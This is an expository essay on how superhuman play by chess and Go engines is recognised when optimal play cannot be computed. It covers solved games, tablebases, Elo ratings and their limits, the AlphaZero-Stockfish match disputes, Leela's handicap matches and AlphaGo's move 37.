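# Recognising superhuman play when optimal play cannot be computed

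## Optimal play, and why it is unknown in chess and Go

Chess and Go are games for two players who move in turn, see the whole board and use no dice. Programs that choose moves in such games are called engines, and the best engines beat the best human players in both. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, describes the strength of these programs as "far beyond human". It also says of openings and middlegames that "no human or computer knows what perfect play is". These statements seem to conflict, because tests are normally marked against the right answers. But there is almost no dispute about who plays better in chess and Go, even though nobody has the right answers for most positions.

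A program is superhuman if it reliably beats the strongest human players under normal conditions. A move is optimal if it keeps the best result that the player can force against any defence. The rules determine which moves are optimal, regardless of how well people play and even in positions where no one can compute the answer.

### The value of a position

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, starts from the theorem that every chess position falls into one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The theorem holds because chess has no element of chance, both players see everything, and the fifty-move rule (a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move) ends every game. A position's class is its game-theoretic value. Shannon likens the result to an existence theorem, since every position has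 a value but there is no practical method for finding it.

In principle, one can find the value by working backward from the end of the game, which is called backward induction or minimax. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and then the game ends. A White win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a White loss as −1.

| White's move | Results of Black's three replies | Value of the move |
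|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, −1 | −1 |
| B | +1, +1, 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Black picks the reply that is worst for White, which gives the last column. White then picks the highest number in that column. The position is a draw, and B and C are both optimal. In a longer game the same two steps alternate all the way back to the first move. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes the procedure as a single recursion. Let V(p) be the value of position p for the player to move. If the game is over at p, V(p) is the result. Otherwise

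V(p) = the maximum, over all legal moves m, of −V(p·m),

where p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign is there because one player's gain is the other's loss. Takizawa also points out that the way one scores finished games matters. If only win, draw and loss count, one set of moves may be optimal; if the margin counts, another. In chess there is no margin, but games of Go and Othello end with a score, so there one has to say which is meant.

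### The size of the tree

Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position in chess, so one move by each side gives about 10^3 possibilities. A typical game, which he took to be 40 moves by each side, then has about 10^120 variations. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, puts the number of possible move sequences at about b^d, where b is the number of legal moves per position and d is the length of the game. It uses b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, which gives roughly 10^123 sequences, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go, which gives roughly 10^360.

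Nobody will ever write out trees of that size, but b^d overstates the work needed to find optimal play. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position. Shannon put the number of chess positions at roughly 10^43, and *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives a range of 10^40 to 10^50. A proof can also skip most of the tree. In the small example, once White knows that B is worth a draw, finding Black's winning reply to A is enough to rule out A without examining the other two replies. Alpha-beta search, the standard method that exploits this, examines only about b^(d/2) positions in the best case, which for chess is still around 10^62.

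A better guide to what is feasible is what people have managed to solve.

### Solved games

Specialists distinguish three degrees of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the value of the starting position but not a way to achieve it. In Hex, for example, the first player wins with optimal play, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. Shannon gives another example, a variant of chess in which players may pass. Either White has a winning first move, or White can pass, and Black then faces the mirror image of a position in which the player to move had no win. White can therefore at least draw, although the proof doesn't show which moves to play.

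A weak solution gives the value of the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. Schaeffer and colleagues found one for checkers by computing the exact value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 3.9 × 10^13 of them, and searching forward from the start until every line the proof needed reached one of these positions. They started in 1989, stopped for some years because the problem was too hard for the machines of the time, and finished in 2007. They proved that checkers is a draw with optimal play. The forward search had to examine only about 10^14 of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions.

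Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reported a weak solution of Othello on the standard board, again a draw. The paper is a preprint, and Takizawa calls the result "just above the criteria" because the program still needs a lot of computing to find its move in some positions. Other researchers have accepted the result. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) cites checkers and Othello as its two examples of weakly solved games, and discusses Go and chess as games that remain unsolved.

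A strong solution gives the value of every position that can arise in a game. In *Awari is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) strongly solved awari, an African game of sowing and capturing, by searching all 889,063,398,406 positions. *Pentago is a first player win* gives a strong solution of pentago, which has more than three thousand times as many positions as awari.

| Game | Degree | Result with optimal play | Positions | Source |
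|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, large boards | ultra-weak | first player wins | – | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Go-Moku | weak | first player wins | – | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Checkers | weak | draw | 5 × 10^20 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Othello | weak | draw | about 10^28 | Takizawa |
| Awari | strong | draw | 8.9 × 10^11 | Romein and Bal |
| Pentago | strong | first player wins | 3.0 × 10^15 | *Pentago is a first player win* |

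Chess has not been solved to any degree. The Othello proof searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, less than one in a billion of the total. If chess has 10^43 positions, searching the same fraction would mean examining about 10^33, a million billion times as many as for Othello. This is only a rough indication of the difficulty, because there is no reason the fraction should be the same for both games. Takizawa thinks chess may be the next major game to be weakly solved, but that this might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

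Go is much further from being solved. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) gives values for boards of up to 30 points. Black takes the whole board on 5×5 and wins by 4 on 5×6. On boards with at least two rows, the effort grows about tenfold for every two or three points added, and Kharma and Schintke consider 6×6 beyond reach without a qualitative advance. If the trend held up to the full board's 361 points, which is another crude extrapolation, the effort would grow by a factor of at least 10^110.

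Their work also shows how much the value can depend on the details of the rules. On a 4×7 board, two correct computations give different results because they use different repetition rules. Black captures everything and wins by 28 under the simplified rule that earlier solvers used. Under positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position, Black wins by only 12, and White can save a group at one point in the line that those solvers published as optimal.

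### Tablebases

Optimal play is known for chess positions with few pieces left. A database called a tablebase gives the exact value and the best moves for every such position. Its makers start from the checkmates and work backward. They mark a position as a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. They repeat this until they find no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Because captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, the tables for those positions have to be built first.

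*7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, reports that there are 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions with seven pieces and that the tables fit into 18.4 terabytes. In one of these positions the winning side needs 1,034 half-moves before it can make a winning capture, although under the fifty-move rule the position is a draw. With eight pieces there are about 90 times as many positions. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess server Lichess, describes partial eight-piece tables that anyone can consult online. They cover positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn on the same file block each other. These are only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the ones that players actually reach. Full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", and a game starts with 32 pieces.

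Go has nothing comparable. Chess positions become simpler as pieces are captured, but Go, as Haque and colleagues explain, does not become simpler as the game goes on. Exact answers exist for small Go boards and certain specially built endgame problems.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine uses an estimate in place of the unknown value. It searches through possible continuations, stops well before the end of the game, and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. It then carries the scores back up the tree, much as in the small example above. Shannon's illustrative evaluation counts material (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1) and adjusts for weak pawns and mobility. AlphaGo uses neural networks instead. A policy network proposes moves from the position alone, so that the search can concentrate on a few of them, and a value network estimates who will win,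 so that the search can stop early. AlphaGo averages the evaluations from many simulated continuations, whereas Shannon's scheme takes strict maxima and minima. Silver and colleagues note that this kind of search converges to optimal play as the number of simulations grows without limit. In practice, search is limited, so an engine chooses the move that its estimates rate best, and those estimates can be wrong.

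### Why optimal and strong differ

If Black replies at random in the small tree, move B scores 2/3 on average, A scores 1/3 and C scores 0. B and C are both optimal, but B wins two games in three and C never wins. A is a blunder that loses by force, yet it scores higher than C against this opponent. A player who makes optimal moves, which guarantee the best possible result against the best defence, may therefore not be the strongest when strength is judged by results against the opponents one actually meets.

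In chess, many moves can be equally optimal because a position has only three possible values: win, draw or loss. Judging by master games, Shannon supposed that the starting position is a draw. If it is, every move that keeps the draw is optimal. A player who trades pieces at every chance and one who keeps setting the opponent difficult problems may both be playing optimally. Shannon remarks that two perfect players would look at the board before the first move, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

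The values win, draw and loss don't measure how hard a position is to play. Lichess describes a position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov in which only one move draws for Black, a bishop retreat into the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. A tablebase gives that position the same value as one with two bare kings, though it is much harder for a person to defend.

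Even in a solved game, a strategy that guarantees the value of the starting position may miss chances to win after an opponent's mistake. The checkers strategy never loses, but Schaeffer and colleagues say their proof may not show how to win when an opponent blunders. Takizawa gives the same warning about the Othello program. Takizawa's later "semi-strong" solution fixes this by covering every position that can arise as long as one of the two players plays optimally. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that solving checkers would establish computers as better than all fallible humans. This is right head to head in the sense that nobody can beat the program, but in a tournament full of weak players, a program that only guarantees draws could finish behind a human champion who makes mistakes but wins many games.

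### Three different claims

People who praise an engine may mean that it is better than any human, that it is close to optimal, or that it has no exploitable weaknesses. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

The first claim is about results against people. In checkers it came true before anyone could check the second. Schaeffer and colleagues report that their program Chinook was much stronger than all human players by 1996, eleven years before they had the proof. Edgar Allan Poe mixed up the first two claims when he argued that a famous chess automaton must have a man hidden inside because a real machine would always win. There was a man inside, but as Shannon observed, Poe's inference was bad, since a machine can play well and still lose.

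Measuring how close an engine comes to optimal play requires game-theoretic values. Haque and colleagues count a move as a mistake if it changes the value of the position, for instance from a win to a draw, so their standard can be applied directly only where someone has computed the values. There is also indirect evidence that the best programs do not play optimally, because when they play against copies of themselves, White wins some games and Black wins others. The starting position has one fixed value, so with optimal play either the same side would win every game or every game would be a draw. These programs therefore make mistakes that change the result, though perhaps nobody can identify the moves.

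The third claim covers every possible opponent, including one who has studied the program and prepared for it alone. Exploitability is how much the best such opponent gains beyond the value of the game. An optimal strategy has zero exploitability, but one that is nearly optimal only in the sense that it rarely errs can still be very exploitable. For example, a program could play perfectly except in one odd kind of position that human players never reach. It would win all its matches against them, and a count of its errors in ordinary games would be zero, but an opponent who knew about the odd position and could steer the game towards it would win every time. Something close to this has happened to KataGo, a very strong Go program, which Haque and colleagues describe as blind to a certain kind of surrounding attack.

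## What ratings and match results measure

The most direct evidence that a program is superhuman is a record of its games against people. The usual way to turn such records into numbers is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Elo ratings are fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. This doesn't require knowing which moves were good, so Elo ratings work in games that nobody has solved.

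### The Elo formula

If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Players with equal ratings should each score 50%. A lead of 100 points predicts 64%, 200 points 76%, 400 points 91% and 800 points 99%. The formula also works in the other direction: a player who scores a share p of the points performs 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points above the opponent.

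Each 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds by ten. If A outscores B by ten to one, and B outscores C by ten to one, the formula predicts that A will outscore C by a hundred to one, whether or not A and C have ever met. This strong assumption rules out non-transitivity, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The model also assumes that strength stays constant during the games, that one game has no effect on the next, and that a draw is worth exactly half a win. None of this is strictly true of people, who get tired and learn their opponents' habits, and the assumption about draws causes problems for engines too.

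Chess federations update ratings after each game or event. The new rating is R + K(S − E), where R is the old rating, S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K sets how fast ratings move. FIDE, the international federation, uses K = 10 for top players. A 2800 player has an expected score of 0.64 against a 2700 player, and so gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 1.4 for a draw.

Researchers who test programs usually fit all the ratings at once, choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable. With these ratings, each player's predicted total score equals their actual total. This fails for a player who has won every game, because the expected score per game, E, is always below 1, so no finite rating is high enough. BayesElo, a widely used fitting program, avoids the problem with a prior assumption that players are not infinitely far apart, which has much the same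 effect as adding a few imaginary draws.

DeepMind used BayesElo to rate AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi purely from self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the rating formula with e where the usual one has 10. With e, a 400-point lead would mean a 73% chance of winning instead of 91%. This is probably a slip of notation, because *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) equates a 200-point lead with a 75% chance of winning, which fits base 10 and not base e (62%).

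### How much a match can show

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. A score of 80% corresponds to a rating advantage of 400 × log10(4), or about 240 points, but five games are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's true chance of winning each game runs from about 28%, at which it would win four or more games 2.5% of the time, to about 99.5%, at which it would lose at least one game 2.5% of the time. In rating points, the interval runs from about −160 to over +900, so the match score alone is consistent with Lee Sedol being the better player or being far weaker.

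A later version, AlphaGo Master, played the strongest professionals online around the turn of 2017 and won 60–0. The best-fitting value of p is then 1, which corresponds to an infinite rating difference, so the result gives only a lower bound on the program's lead. A program with a 94% chance of winning each game, equivalent to a lead of about 480 points, would win sixty in a row 2.5% of the time. The result therefore puts AlphaGo Master well ahead of the professionals, but is consistent with a lead of either 600 or 2,000 points.

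The same arithmetic gives sobering results for other famous matches between programs and people. The intervals in the table use only the match scores. Those for Deep Blue are rough, because the usual approximation for games with draws is poor for a match of only six games.

| Match | Program's score | Estimated lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue – Kasparov, 1996 | 2–4 | −120 | about −580 to +90 |
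| Deep Blue – Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ | +58 | about −140 to +310 |
| AlphaGo – Fan Hui, 2015 | 5–0 | no finite value | above −15 |
| AlphaGo – Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | +240 | about −160 to +920 |
| AlphaGo Master – professionals online, 2016–17 | 60–0 | no finite value | above +480 |
| AlphaGo – Ke Jie, 2017 | 3–0 | no finite value | above −150 |

In 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. In the 1997 rematch it won two games, lost one and drew three. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) calls this the first overall win by an engine over a top human player in a classical match, which is played at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. Across the two matches, Kasparov scored 6½ points and successive versions of Deep Blue scored 5½.

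The conditions of the rematch also made it hard to interpret. Kasparov had no collection of the machine's recent games to study, while IBM's team, advised by grandmasters, could study his whole career and adjust the program between games. He resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon judged to be a draw, and he lost the last game in nineteen moves after a poor opening. IBM declined a further match and retired the machine. The 1997 result was historic, but it was quite weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. The evidence that chess engines were stronger than the best humans became strong only over the next decade, when Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006.

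The evidence for AlphaGo accumulated much faster. It won 72 formal games against professionals, including sixty online, and lost one. Most of the online games gave the players only 20 or 30 seconds a move, which favours a machine, but AlphaGo also went 12–1 in slow games against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. Combining these results assumes that later versions were at least as strong as earlier ones, and DeepMind tested this directly. It took the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol and played it against AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games, at the two-hour time limit used in Seoul. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, although it ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips and its opponent used 48.

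The 100–0 result in that match gives only a lower bound of about 570 points on the rating gap, but ratings can provide an estimate. The published ratings, from a tournament with five seconds a move, put AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, Master at 4,858 and the Lee Sedol version at 3,739. The gap of 1,446 points between first and last corresponds to one loss in about 4,000 games, a rate too low to measure in a hundred games. This estimate links players through intermediate opponents, so it assumes that odds multiply along the chain. For one link, between Zero and Master, the 327-point gap predicts a score of 87%, and Zero won 89 of 100 games in a separate match at two hours a side. The model therefore worked well for two closely related programs, one only moderately stronger than the other.

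### Draws

In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a version of the leading conventional engine. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. With draws counted as half, it scored 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. The interval, from about 67 to 134 points, is much narrower than AlphaGo's, both because there were 100 games instead of five and because many were draws. Results of 1 and ½ vary less around their average than results of 1 and 0. If AlphaZero had scored 64% with 64 wins and 36 losses, the interval would have been about twice as wide.

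AlphaZero's 100-point lead combines very different results with White and Black. With White, which moves first, it won 25 games and drew 25, a lead of about 190 points. With Black, it won three and drew 47, a lead of about 20.

Whether 100 points is a large lead depends on how one treats the draws. AlphaZero won all 28 decisive games, and counting only those raises the lower bound to about 340 points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws tend to compress the Elo scale in chess compared with Go or shogi. If chess is a draw with optimal play, as most experts believe, a player can win only when the opponent makes a mistake that turns a drawn position into a lost one. If an engine makes such a mistake in 2% of its games, no opponent can score more than 51% against it, which is a lead of 7 points. Draws almost never happen in Go under the usual professional rules, so its scale has no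 such ceiling.

Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) reports that the vast majority of games between chess engines end in draws, as do those in correspondence chess, where players may use engines. This limits how far even a perfect player could outscore a top engine, although a player who sets harder problems will provoke more mistakes. Small rating differences at the top are therefore a poor measure of how much better one engine understands the game, and estimates of a perfect player's rating are uncertain.

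### The dispute over AlphaZero's match

Many chess programmers did not accept the 2017 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish as a fair test. DeepMind gave each side one minute per move. AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with a 1-gigabyte hash table, the memory where an engine stores positions it has examined so that it need not examine them again. The table had room for about a hundred million entries, while Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, or about four billion a minute.

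Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the small hash table and the fixed time per move. Its developers had put a lot of work into deciding when to think longer, and a limit of exactly one minute per move made that work useless. He added that the version was a year old and that nobody had tested it much with so many threads. Other critics pointed out that Stockfish had no opening book (a store of prepared opening moves), and that nobody could say how much ordinary hardware equals four of Google's chips. Counting positions searched doesn't settle the hardware comparison, because AlphaZero searched only 80,000 a second but did much more computation on each.

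Silver and colleagues said they chose their settings to correspond to the conditions of computer chess tournaments. That is fair for the time available per move, but not for the fixed limit or the small hash table. Besides the headline score, their preprint reported twelve further matches of 100 games, each from a popular human opening. AlphaZero won these overall, with 290 wins, 886 draws and 24 losses. So even this version of Stockfish could sometimes beat it, and its lead in those games was closer to 80 rating points than 100.

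DeepMind's main reply was a new match, published in *Science* in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with a 32-gigabyte hash table and endgame tablebases. Over 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost 6, a score of 57.45%. This corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, with a 95% interval from 44 to 60. DeepMind also reported that AlphaZero beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

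The critics were right that the conditions mattered, and AlphaZero's lead fell by about half. It is hard to tell how much of that fall came from a better-equipped Stockfish, because longer thinking time also produces more draws, which further shrinks the measured lead. DeepMind was right that AlphaZero was stronger, since 155 wins to 6 losses is too lopsided to be luck. The hardware objection was the only one that no match could answer, because a result between two programs always depends on the machines they run on. That objection doesn't affect the comparison with people, since Stockfish had long been far stronger than any human.

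### Detecting very small gains

Most improvements in engines are now tiny, and a hundred games are too few to detect them. The Spectator's *Robot Wars* reports that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods, beat Stockfish 52.5–47.5 in the 2020 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. That score corresponds to a lead of about 17 Elo points. If about seven in ten games were draws, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −20 to +55. Because that range includes zero, the match doesn't establish that Leela was the stronger program.

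An improvement of 2 Elo points raises the expected score by less than 0.3 percentage points. With 60% draws, a measured gain of that size needs about 46,000 games for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, and a gain of 1 point needs four times as many. Stockfish's developers play these games on volunteers' computers at fast time controls. They play each opening twice with the colours reversed, so that neither version benefits from the starting position. They also choose openings that give one side a clear advantage, because balanced ones would lead to too many draws. This partly offsets the way draws shrink score differences, because the better version has a chance to win with the favoured side and still draw with the other.

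Stockfish's developers use the results so far to decide when to stop a test, rather than fixing the number of games in advance. They compare two hypotheses, for example that a change adds nothing and that it adds 2 rating points. As the results come in, they compute how much more probable those results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. With error rates of 5% in each direction, they accept the change when the ratio reaches 19 to 1, reject it at 1 to 19, and otherwise keep playing. Bad changes usually fail early, which saves a lot of computing time. Thousands of small improvements tested this way have made Stockfish much stronger without anyone needing to know the optimal move.

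Testing an engine against its own previous version measures improvement against a similar opponent. A change that helps in this test may help less against a different engine, and may not help against an opponent who plays in an unusual way.

### Ratings have meaning only within a pool

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, R_B − R_A. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating of 2800 has meaning only as a measure of how a player has done against a particular group of opponents, known as a pool. Ratings from two pools can be compared only to the extent that members of one pool have played members of the other.

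Grandmaster Larry Kaufman ran a series of online blitz games (with a few minutes for the whole game) between strong human players and a version of Leela, in which Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) rates the program's performance in those same games at 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2614 on FIDE's classical scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com.

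A DeepMind network shows a bigger gap, this time on a single website. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to predict Stockfish's evaluations and let it choose moves without search. It then played blitz games on Lichess, against only humans in some periods and only programs in others. It earned a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against programs. The same network earned both ratings, although a gap that large on one scale would predict a 97% score for the higher-rated player.

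Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the network's ratings against humans and against programs. First, humans tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and the network sometimes fails to make progress when it is winning because it scores many different moves as equally good. Second, most humans on Lichess rarely play programs, so few games connect the two pools. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably. Ruoss and colleagues do not try to separate the three. The first and third describe real differences in the network's results against each kind of opponent, which a single rating can't represent. The second concerns whether ratings from the two pools are on the same scale. They claim grandmaster strength only against human opponents.

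Stockfish produced the network's training data. With the same short thinking time it used for that task, it had a rating of 2713 against programs on Lichess, lower than the network's 2895 against humans. But when both played in the same tournament, Stockfish was rated about 400 points higher.

Ratings from different pools of players often appear side by side. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) gives the April 2026 ratings of Stockfish and Leela as 3652 and 3444, and the network's 2895 in the same sentence. The first two come from one list of engines playing each other at slow time controls, so the difference between them is meaningful and implies that Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela. Subtracting the network's rating from either one gives a meaningless number. The same is true of the gap of about 850 points between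 Stockfish and the best human players, who are rated around 2800 on FIDE's list. Everyone agrees that Stockfish is much stronger, but the gap doesn't measure how much, because engines and top human players have hardly played each other on even terms for almost twenty years.

The gap is even more extreme in Go, where the strongest networks in KataGo's public training run have ratings near 13,500, while the best human professional stands near 3,850 on a widely used list. If the scales matched, that professional would win about one game in 10^24 against those networks. But KataGo's ratings come from games among the run's own networks, each compared with similar ones, and small gains add up over hundreds of generations. No games against humans connect the highest of these ratings to the human list. Amateurs have beaten very strong versions of KataGo by copying a method that an adversarial program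 discovered, which would be practically impossible if the rating gap applied to those games.

DeepMind announced that AlphaGo Master was about three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, a huge margin in Go. In 2017, Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team explained that the figure came from games between the two programs, and warned not to expect the same margin against a human the program had never played.

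### Handicap games

When one side wins every game, more games on even terms add very little information. Each game is most informative when the score is near 50%. Over a hundred games without draws, the standard error of the estimated rating lead is about 35 points if the true score is 50%, and about 175 if it is 99%. A handicap brings the score back towards the middle. It also expresses the margin in terms players understand, as the size of the head start the weaker side needs.

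In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player places extra stones on the board before play begins, and each stone corresponds to roughly one amateur rank. Even the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui gave four stones to the best earlier programs and won most of the games, including 77% of those against Crazy Stone. There is less evidence from games against humans. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and won in 77 moves. In December 2019 Lee Sedol played his farewell match against the Korean program HanDol. He won one game and lost one with a two-stone handicap, and lost the game on even terms. These results suggest a margin of around two stones over the very best players at that time, but three handicap games are too few to establish it with much confidence.

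Chess has a longer record of handicap games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its own pieces. Between 2024 and 2026, versions of Leela gave titled players odds of a knight, a rook and even most of a queen. Most people had long assumed that a grandmaster with an extra knight would beat any opponent, since a knight is normally far more than enough to win.

| Date | Human player | Leela plays without | Time per side | Human – Leela |
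|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | mixed, fast | 7–3 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | 3–15 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | mixed, fast | 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | 4½–3½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | ½–8½ |
| mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | blitz | 2–14 |
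| mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | 4½–9½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players, mostly masters or near it | rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 9–22 |
| early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen, for a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, but Navara won comfortably and Liang lost badly. The program had changed between the two matches. Navara played an ordinary Leela network with a setting called contempt. This setting makes an engine play as if its opponent were the weaker player, so it seeks complications where it would otherwise play safe. Sadler (2024) mentions in *GM David Navara* that contempt made the match possible. Liang played a network trained specially for games with a missing piece. An earlier specialised network had beaten Lenderman, a result that Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) presents as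 a milestone.

A handicap result measures skill at handicap chess as well as general strength. Leela was already far beyond human level in ordinary chess when Navara beat it at a handicap, and it did better against Liang because it had been trained for lost positions. As far as anyone can tell, a player who starts a rook down loses against optimal play. Every legal move is then optimal, because all of them lose, and Leela's skill lies entirely in making the win hard for the human. If Leela wins or draws from such a start, the human made at least one mistake that changed the value of the position.

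Chess forum users argued about whether this amounts to trickery in a discussion that began with Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. One participant wrote that the program chooses the trickiest move instead of the strongest, and that this would probably fail against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that the program is right to avoid exchanging pieces against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four. He added that the handicap versions did far better than any normal engine in tests against programs that imitate human play, and were probably also better against conventional engines, though by a smaller margin. His argument about exchanges is convincing, but the program's success still depends on the opponent, because it can win from a lost position only if the opponent makes mistakes.

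People make more mistakes when they have less time. Benjamin, whose FIDE rating was 2473, started with an extra knight and beat Leela over eight slow games, winning two, losing one and drawing five (reported by Kaufman in an exchange with Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025). That same week Caruana, then second in the world, also had an extra knight but lost to Leela 8½–½ in blitz. Caruana is a much stronger player than Benjamin, so the time limit must account for most of the difference. Leela hardly uses the extra time, and spent only a second or two on each move in the slow games.

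The best measurement of this effect comes from a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025. The players competed in person at a club, which ruled out cheating, and prizes gave them a reason to try hard. Leela played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. Its opponents had an average FIDE rating of 2166, so Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates that its 71% score amounts to a performance rating of 2321. The same program, also without a rook, had scored 75% in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, for a performance rating of 2909. The gap of nearly 600 points is larger than the roughly 500 that Kaufman gives as the usual difference in quality between blitz and slow chess. However, his sample of slow games was small, and many of the players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings.

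Leela also performed better against stronger opponents. Its performance rating against the titled players in Jerusalem was 2417, about a hundred points above its overall figure. Kaufman attributes this to the program treating every opponent as strong enough to score 50%, so it lets weaker players repeat moves and take an early draw, while stronger players decline and play on. Under the Elo model, a player's performance should not depend on who the opponents are, but Leela's did, for a reason unrelated to the quality of its individual moves.

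Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it played without a rook, and with a player rated about 2600 if it played without a knight. If he is right, the world's best players, rated 150 to 250 points above 2600, should still win a slow match with an extra knight. In blitz, Leela's advantage over them is larger than a rook, since Nakamura also lost the match at rook odds, but apparently smaller than the difference between a queen and a knight. Xiong won at those odds after a losing first day, and he was the only grandmaster or international master to finish with more wins than losses in the slightly longer blitz games.

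## Moves that experts first took for mistakes

Match results apply to whole games, which in Go often last more than two hundred moves. But much of the popular belief that programs see more deeply than people comes from stories about single moves that experts first thought were wrong and later admired. The most famous such move is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016.

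### Move 37

Lee, playing White, had a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, in a largely open part of the board. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a black stone diagonally above Lee's, on the fifth line. Go players use this move to press an opponent's stone down towards the edge. It is routine against a stone on the third line, but it looks bad against one on the fourth because the opponent can extend underneath and take an extra row of territory. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, which retells the match from a Go player's point of view, explains that the move seemed to give White territory when its usual purpose is to limit it.

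Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called the move very surprising. His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said he had never seen a human play such a move, and soon found it beautiful. Lee had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but Google DeepMind quotes him as saying this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

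After the match, DeepMind put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, in a statement reproduced on the website History of Information. The figure estimates how rarely a human would choose the move, though people often repeat it as if it measured the move's quality. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have picked this one about thirty times as often. Human players concentrate on a handful of candidate moves, so most of the other empty points probably had tiny probabilities too, and nearly all of those moves would have been terrible. DeepMind gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game 4, which was mostly judged unsound in later analysis.

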